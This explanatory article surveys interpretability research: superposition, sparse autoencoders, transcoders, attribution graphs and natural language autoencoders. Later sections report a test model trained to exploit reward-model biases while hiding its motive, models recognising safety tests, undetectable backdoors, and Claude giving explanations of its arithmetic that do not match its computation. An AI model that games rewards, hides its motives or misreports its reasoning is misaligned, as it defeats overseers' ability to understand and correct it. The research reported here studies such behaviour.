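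Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies Claude at Anthropic, explained in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that the people who train a model only give it tasks and have it improve, so they end up with a working model but no explanation of how it works. He compares his job to finding out how a mouse works, where researchers see which parts become active, switch one off and check what stops. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares training to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but doesn't determine the exact structure.

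Even the purpose of a single grid of weights can be ambiguous. Beckmann points out that there are two ways to read any multiplication by a grid. On one reading, each output adds up evidence from many inputs, so the weights describe a pattern to detect. On the other, each input brings up a stored list of associated outputs, so the weights hold information to retrieve. Both readings give the same numbers, so which is better can't be determined mathematically.

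Beckmann suggests a way to distinguish retrieving a fact from forming a pattern out of several inputs. For each output feature, the size of the largest incoming weight is divided by the sum of the sizes of all the incoming weights. Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.9, which looks like one trigger retrieving a fact. Three weights of 1 give 0.33, which looks like several inputs forming a pattern. Nobody has yet shown that this ratio separates real cases, and researchers would first have to find the features, because the method doesn't work on raw neurons.

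### Neurons with several meanings

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, neuron 4e:55 responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

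Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If 4e:55 is active, someone who can't see the picture can't tell whether it shows a cat or a car. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights harder to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the one weight between them affects 25 possible links. As recently as March 2026, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues) called polysemantic neurons a key barrier to interpreting language models.

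A neuron can be polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features point along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity for this kind of reason. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it.

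### Superposition in numbers

Superposition lets a network represent more features than its activations have dimensions, in the same way that it lets a grid of weights store extra facts. In two dimensions, only two features can be at right angles. A third fits if the features overlap. Let A, B and C be vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

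The overlap between any two of them is their dot product, which is cos 120° = −0.5. To read how strongly a feature is present, the next part of the network takes the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction. It can then apply a threshold that turns negative readings into zero. With each active feature at strength 1, the results are:

| Active features | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | After the threshold |
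|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the threshold removes the false readings and recovers A perfectly. When A and B are both active, each subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading, so both come out at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were active.

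The network could avoid this by keeping A and B at right angles and dropping C. It would then read A and B correctly every time but always miss C. Which arrangement works better depends on how often the features are active. The table gives the average squared error for each, if the features occur independently:

| How often each feature is active | All three, overlapping | A and B only |
|---|---|---|
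| 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

At 50 per cent, the features collide so often that dropping C is slightly better. At 1 per cent, collisions are so rare that overlapping cuts the error by a factor of about 66. Most of what a language model has to represent also comes up rarely. Few passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and hardly any mention it along with the Battle of Evesham.

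Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that ordinary training can find such arrangements. Their small networks compressed a list of feature strengths, x, into a shorter vector and then tried to rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has one column for each feature, b is a set of learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps, so for A, B and C the matrix would have 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When every feature was always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

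Features arranged in a pentagon overlap more than features arranged in a triangle, so the network can confuse them in more ways. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a plain-language guide, gives the example of a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at once and ends up with something close to "apple".

These networks only had to reproduce lists of features that the researchers had chosen. The experiments show that superposition is possible and when it is useful, but not how much of it a chatbot's model contains. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes later research by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The models represented all of their tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions, using vectors that overlapped.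 The strength of the overlaps fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, which is the same rate at which squared overlaps between random directions shrink.

This is good evidence of superposition in the vectors for tokens at the output, but weaker evidence of it in the neurons inside the MLPs. Some concepts may not be represented as separate directions at all. *The world inside neural networks* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, reports that days of the week and months lie on loops in the activations, while years lie on smooth curves. A researcher who finds seven separate directions for the days could miss that the days are arranged in order around a loop.

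### Many small contributions

The score for "Paris" is a sum of contributions from across the network. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 of these contributions come from single neurons, and many may be tiny but still matter together. Suppose "Paris" leads the next candidate by 6 points, with 20 neurons together supplying 2 points and another 40,000 supplying 0.0001 each. Any list short enough to read would account for only about a third of the lead. Removing any one of the 40,000 would make no visible difference, so a researcher who tested them individually might conclude that none of them mattered.

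Neurons also affect what later neurons do. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and in nearly all of them the two neurons are in different layers, so the earlier one can affect the later one. Checking every pair at one per second would take about 1,500 years. Most pairs probably have almost no effect on a given answer, but which ones matter changes with the question. A component's effect can also depend on what the others are doing, so checking pairs may not be enough, and there are nearly 5 quadrillion groups of three neurons. A model may also have several ways to reach the same word, as with the alternative paths to facts such as Angela Merkel's language.

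GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a modern model as having millions of neurons and trillions of connections. Bricken and colleagues chose a model with one layer and 512 neurons. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes the engineering needed to apply standard research methods to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Such models also reason over many steps and use outside tools, so an explanation of one token covers only a small part of what led to the answer.

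### Are most neurons readable after all?

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that most neurons have one main function, and that researchers missed this because of poor tools, poor explanations and badly trained early models. His argument challenges the usual account of neurons, which he helped create. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented 4e:55 as a mixture of cats and cars, and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

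Cammarata's first piece of evidence is 4e:55 itself, which he thinks detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. In a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. He also reports more than a hundred neurons in the same network that each respond to one pose across cars, dogs and other objects.

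The blogger thezvi quotes some of Cammarata's examples from language models in *I Can See Everything*. One neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". Another neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalisation. He thinks it explains most neurons that seem to have several meanings, because each new meaning branches off from an earlier one. Superposition, in contrast, would combine unrelated meanings in one neuron because they rarely occur at the same time.

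In 2023, his project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, using modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. His estimates for Qwen3-32B are for "neuron poles". A pole is presumably either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, since neurons in a model like Qwen can take both signs and may respond to different things on each side. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7 per cent have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent.

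The jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is less dramatic than it looks. The first figure comes from a strict test that counted a neuron only if a written explanation accounted for enough of the variation in its activity. The newer figures count neurons with one main meaning, even if they also have offshoots and weaker responses that the description doesn't cover. The 90 per cent figure is also for a different model. thezvi makes the same objection to the comparison, although he considers the work an important update. Sampling error is a smaller worry, since it is only about 4 points either way for 70 per cent of 500 neurons.

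Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and worked on the Colosseum study, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, meaning they have more than one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

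His objection is serious because a clever observer can find a common theme in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, warships, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to show that a real pattern can look like a jumble, but it also shows how easily someone could make up an explanation for a random list after seeing it. A good description has to predict which new inputs will and won't activate the neuron. "V shape" does fairly well by that standard, because 4e:55 responds to a fox's face but not to a dobermann's or a snail's shell.

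Even if 4e:55 detects one shape, earlier work on the same network suggests that a catalogue of its neurons could still miss some of its features. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features spread across several neurons. The known curve-detecting neurons left gaps, and Gorton found additional curve detectors that filled some of them but were not apparent from individual neurons. Some polysemantic neurons also split into features with clearer meanings.

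Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary. He has promised a technical companion paper, and the findings have not been peer reviewed. Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees, but The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. The case for readable neurons is promising but still depends largely on one researcher's judgements. It also doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere, since the vectors in the stream can overlap even if most neurons have clear functions.

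### From a neuron to a whole answer

Suppose Cammarata is right, and a researcher has a good label for nearly every neuron in a chatbot's model. The chatbot then credits Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write, as Claude did. The researcher could list the active neurons and might find ones for AI researchers, deep learning and paper titles. These labels would be far more useful than a list of numbers because they could show, for example, that the model had connected Karpathy's name to the right field.

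The labels alone wouldn't show which of those neurons led to the wrong title, so the researcher would still need activation patching to find out. Neuron labels also leave out the attention heads, which carry information from Karpathy's name to the answer.

Neurons are also hard to interpret because they act together. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers could understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For instance, a neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when it is active along with one for socks, so researchers could label both neurons correctly and still not know what they do together.

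Small gaps in understanding individual neurons also add up. If an explanation depends on 20 neurons, and each has a 90 per cent chance of having one clear job, the chance that all 20 do is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). If neurons with two related jobs also count as readable, the chance rises to 97 per cent for each neuron and about 54 per cent for all 20. This calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats the neurons as independent. Cammarata compares the work to a crossword, where each solved part makes the neighbouring ones easier. He therefore expects that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts related to something like deception.

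He also now thinks of neurons more as control flow, the part of a program that determines which steps run next. On that view, "V shape" describes only what activates 4e:55. To explain an answer, a researcher would also need to know what the neuron lets through to later layers and what it blocks, which depends on the many neurons it connects to.

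## What research tools recover of the process and what they miss

### Sparse autoencoders

A list of neuron labels will miss any concept that the model spreads over many neurons. Researchers look for such concepts with sparse autoencoders, the helper networks that picked out features for familiar names in Gemma. They usually train one on activations from a single layer of a finished model. It works in two steps:

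f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is an activation vector with perhaps several thousand entries. The encoder, W_e and b_e, turns it into a code, f, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. There may be millions of features, but ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most are inactive for any one x. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's number in the code and adds up the results, plus a fixed offset, to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights to reduce:

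loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, with weight λ. Without the penalty, the code could use thousands of features at once and would be no easier to read than x. The columns of W_d must keep a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and stretching the columns. After training, researchers label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

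The penalty can lead the autoencoder to learn features that the model doesn't use as units. Suppose a model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "car" as (−0.5, 0.87), so that a text about a red car gives their sum, (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with one feature for "red" and one for "car" reconstructs this sum exactly with both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single feature for "red car" also reconstructs it exactly, for a penalty of λ. If red cars are common enough in the training text, the autoencoder will probably learn the combined feature, even though the model represents "red" and "car" separately.

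### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the model, but not how the model calculated them. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can replace the MLP with it. They can then follow the calculation from one labelled feature to another instead of through thousands of neurons with mixed meanings.

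Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the Dallas graph. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here a_ℓ is the sparse code at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP's output there. JumpReLU works like ReLU but also sets small positive values to zero. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty. This penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it mainly limits how many features are active.

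The researchers trained transcoders of several sizes for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small 18-layer model. The largest had these results:

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Active per token, on average | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Even with 30 million features, more than a fifth of what Claude's MLPs produce is missing from the reconstruction. Errors in early layers also affect later ones. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident.

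### Building an attribution graph

A substitute that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original's answers. The researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt. To build an attribution graph, they:

1. Run the real model on the prompt and record its activations, attention weights and normalisation factors.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add an error term at each layer and position to make up the difference from the real MLP's output.
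3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
4. Calculate the effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the scores of the candidate next tokens.
5. Remove the features and effects that contribute little to the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
7. Change some of the features in the real model and check whether the results fit the graph.

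After the third step, the substitute's output exactly matches the real model's because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder missed. The match is therefore no evidence that the two work the same way.

Holding attention and normalisation fixed makes the effects between features linear. Each effect is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input, before the threshold, is the sum of the effects on it. In an invented example, the score for "basketball" is the sum of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from a feature for basketball, 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 from one for naming a sport, and 0.7 from error terms. The error terms, which have no readable explanation, make up a fifth of the total of 3.5.

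Even a short prompt can produce millions of effects, so the researchers have to prune the graph. They measure what is lost with a completeness score, which is higher when the inputs to important parts of the graph come from features rather than error terms. Anything they prune counts as an error. For one prompt in which the model completes an acronym, the results were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
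|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A node here is a token, a feature at one position, an error term or a candidate output. A person can just about study a graph of 55 nodes, but almost a third of the explanation is missing from it. The diagrams in published papers are simpler still, because researchers group nodes and leave out parts they consider uninteresting, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem.

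### Checking the graph against the model

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", to which it assigns a 65 per cent probability. Its graph has two main paths. In one, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features that support several sports, including football. In the other, Jordan's name activates features for basketball, which raise the score for "basketball" and lower the score for "football". This fits the additive account of recall.

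To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the real model. Suppressing either the Jordan group or the sport group greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but affected the other group much less, as expected if the paths are separate.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair, which supports answers ending in 5. The other paths support answers in roughly the right range, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, Claude answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The graph correctly separated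 the two kinds of calculation but couldn't be used to predict the exact result of suppressing their features.

Some of these checks are weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues point out that because the researchers hold the activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, direct effects before that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, which could have contradicted the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and reported the result for the layer with the largest effect.

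In broader tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The same change made in the substitute and in the real model produced fairly similar results one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each layer after that. A graph is therefore more reliable about a feature's effect a few layers later than about a long chain of effects.

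### Most prompts remain unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. This estimate is rough, and no fixed test determines what counts as satisfying. It measures the share of prompts, not the share of Claude's processing that they understand. Even in the successful cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

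Attention is one of the main gaps. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph of this prediction shows that the earlier "Sally" supports it, but not why attention selected that word, because the graph takes the attention weights as given. An older method can trace the selection to an induction head.

The same gap appears when Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that Claude answers "B" because of a feature that is active after the letter B in the list of options. It leaves out how Claude determined that 1945, the year beside that letter, was correct. The researchers looked further and found three features that respond to correct options and affect the answer, but they still had to guess how attention uses them. This limitation matters for ordinary use because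 many errors in a chatbot with search involve copying the wrong detail from a document.

Error terms can also make up much of a graph. In one case, a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malicious software, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this.

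A graph normally shows only active features, but an inactive one can be just as important. For example, Claude's "can't answer" features matter most when a familiar name has suppressed them. Researchers found these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin. Without a second prompt to compare, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features for one that should have been active.

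Feature labels can also suggest broader coverage than the features have. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger dictionaries made features even narrower, a problem called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over cases from a broader one. They give the example of a feature for American cities that leaves out New York and Los Angeles because those have their own features.

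Even a regular pattern can be hard to label. Judging from examples of text, the researchers initially mistook the feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. They could correct this by testing the feature on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. No such complete test exists for a feature labelled "unknown person".

Other researchers can now look for these failures in downloadable models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, which hosts an interactive version.

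### Several explanations for one answer

The choice of substitute also affects the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should be completed with "Denmark". A graph made with a separate transcoder at each layer contained a chain of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it left out features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the separate transcoders showed. If the real model works that way, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism even though it reproduces the answer.

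Sparse dictionaries can also describe the same activations in more than one way, as in the red car example, which has two exact descriptions. Different research teams have found different features in the same model. Each dictionary may contain real information about the activations, but researchers can't assume that its entries are the model's own building blocks.

Better measurement won't always identify a single explanation. Suppose a network gives a discount to anyone who is a student or a pensioner, but not to someone who is both. Let S and P be 1 if the customer is a student or a pensioner, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is S + P − 2SP, which researchers could explain in two ways:

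- It finds customers who belong to at least one group (S + P − SP) and subtracts those who belong to both (SP).
- It finds students who aren't pensioners (S − SP) and pensioners who aren't students (P − SP), and adds the two.

Both descriptions give the right output for every customer. If the network's activations contain S, P and SP, a linear probe could find all four intermediate quantities, and editing any of them could change the output as expected. These results wouldn't show which description was correct. Researchers would need a reason to prefer one set of parts, such as evidence that other calculations in the network also use it.

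Either explanation is good enough for someone who only wants to know whether the network treats student pensioners differently. The ambiguity matters more when researchers want to change one part of a model or predict its behaviour on unfamiliar input. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training text could use different mechanisms from the model and fail on other kinds of text.

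### Making a simpler network

Researchers can also simplify the network before they try to explain it. In November 2025, OpenAI reported on language models it had trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Two layers of 1,000 neurons can have a million connections between them, but if 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, only 1,000 remain, about one for each neuron. Researchers then have far fewer possible routes to check and don't need a substitute network that might work differently.

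The restriction makes the model less capable than an ordinary one trained with the same resources. It also doesn't explain existing chatbots, because developers trained them without it.

### Testing the tools on practical tasks

A feature can have a convincing label and still be of little practical use. In a post linked by Longterm Wiki, Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported negative results from putting sparse autoencoder features to practical use, and they made that research a lower priority. Attempts to use such features for tasks like detecting lies have generally done no better than simpler methods.

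The features may still be meaningful despite these results. A linear probe can be trained directly on examples of the one property researchers want to detect, while a sparse autoencoder has to describe everything in the activations using a limited dictionary. Autoencoders should be more useful when researchers don't know what to look for, but they also did badly in a test of that kind, in which Anthropic compared them with a newer tool.

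### Turning activations into sentences

The newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses ordinary text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two modified copies of the model they wanted to study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector from the original model and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from those paragraphs alone.

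Each step of training works as follows:

1. Take an activation vector h from the original model, which doesn't change.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of h.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description, z, into a vector, R(z).
4. Calculate the error, ‖h − R(z)‖².
5. Adjust the verbaliser to make descriptions with small errors more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

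The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's average error to the error from always guessing the average vector. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives 3, the fraction is 0.7.

This measure does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They also added a penalty when the verbaliser drifted too far. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

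The two copies might still have developed a private code that hid information in the choice or order of words. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also used the carrot couplet to test whether the descriptions related to what the model does. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference between the vectors to Claude's activations. The change worked in about half of the attempts, and one of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious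 mouse". Other lines came out garbled, so the edit did not always give the model a coherent new plan.

The descriptions have helped researchers find explanations that they can then check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations kept mentioning the other language long before the reply began, as if the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer in the original language.

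### A hidden motive in a test model

To test whether the tool could find hidden behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to behave badly. Its training text included an invented Oxford paper on 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's replies during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide its reason for doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the invented paper claimed that reward models prefer them that way.

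An automated auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these habits. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the new tool, without access to the training data. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them.

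The new tool still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts, on a model that the researchers knew had a hidden motive. It also had an advantage, because the researchers had made the verbaliser from a copy of the test model, so it already contained what that model had learned from the invented paper. The choice of layer mattered too, since an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network detected the motive, while one trained two-thirds of the way through detected only individual habits.

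Training data could be more useful than any of these tools. When the auditor's search was limited to the pretraining text, which contained the invented paper, search alone worked well and adding the descriptions didn't improve the results. The new tool seems most valuable when a company lacks the relevant data or doesn't know which part of it matters.

### When the description is wrong

The verbaliser is a language model, so it can invent things. In the carrot example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean history, another named a historical source the passage didn't mention. False claims were usually related to the subject, so a researcher who knew only the general topic might well believe them.

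Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify individual false claims. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

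Researchers can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but they have no similar text for checking a claim about what the model is calculating. In one case they used an attribution graph instead. Opus 4.6 received a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. It answered 491 without mentioning the difference. The descriptions suggested that the model worked out the answer before using the calculator. The graph supported this by showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active from the start and later outweighed the calculator's result.

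The descriptions can also miss things. In a safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The tool's descriptions mentioned this suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model's replies did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion often didn't mention it either.

Using the verbaliser to describe every activation vector takes a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about five million tokens of description. Training the verbaliser also takes a lot of computation. The main stage for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. A linear probe needs far less computation and can run on every token, but it detects only the property that researchers trained it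 to find.

### Useful tools or full understanding

In response to such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on AI safety (Nanda, 2025). The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for a real problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced the change, advises researchers to begin with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its chain of thought, and to develop new ones only if those fail.

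The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead" because he sees no way to understand models both deeply and reliably. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda listed Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests among the studies that had influenced him. That work addressed the specific practical problem that a model that recognises a test might behave differently in real use.

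Anthropic's recent research includes both approaches. It used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbaliser itself as a black box. It has also continued to develop methods for studying mechanisms, including a new kind of sparse autoencoder from its fellows programme, which appeared in the same June 2026 collection as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's description of the J++ lens.

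Critics object that practical tests can lead researchers to neglect understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that studying a model's internals takes extra work but has to compete with methods that avoid this work by treating the model as a black box. Research then survives because it beats those methods on a test, whether or not it explains anything. The essay criticises natural language autoencoders as a poor compromise, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbaliser may invent the reasoning it is supposed to reveal.

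A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the uses of the most important discoveries are almost impossible to predict, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. This is a fair reason to fund some research without an immediate use, but a weaker reason to continue with any particular method, since many lines of research with no clear use never turn out to have one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, may be unable to describe that trigger in words even when mechanistic methods can detect it. A tool that relies on the model to describe its own activations could therefore miss the backdoor. To show that a chatbot has no backdoor, a company needs a method that would detect one if it existed.

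Attribution graphs are far from offering that assurance, since they omit how attention works and contain errors that nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues think attention is one of the most important problems to solve next. They leave open whether gradual improvements to transcoders will be enough or a completely different way of dividing up the network will work better.

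## Whether a chatbot can explain its own answers

Few users could build an attribution graph, but anyone can ask a chatbot how it got its answer. The model generates this explanation with the same loop it uses for every other reply. The text it works from contains the first question and answer, but not the processing that led from one to the other.

Some traces of that processing remain available when the model explains its answer. Attention never draws on later words, so a follow-up question doesn't change the vectors computed for the first answer, provided the product leaves the earlier text unchanged. Attention heads can use those vectors while the model writes its explanation. The explanation could therefore draw on what produced the answer, but ordinary training doesn't require it to. The model learned to explain things from text in which people explain things. People who rate its explanations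 in post-training can't see the vectors, so they can only reward an explanation that sounds right.

### Carrying the one

The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas example asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

Their attribution graph for the "95" in this conversation instead shows the same last-digit and approximate routes as the graph for the bare sum. The last-digit route, which includes a feature for adding 6 and 9, supports answers ending in 5, and the approximate route supports a sum near 92. The graph shows no step that carries a 1. It is incomplete, so a carry could happen elsewhere in the network, but the experiments in which the researchers suppressed these features suggest that much of the answer comes from these two routes.

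The researchers think the mismatch arises because Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many descriptions of carrying the one in its training text. It learned to add through small changes to its weights that made the right digits more likely, without any description of the method those changes produced.

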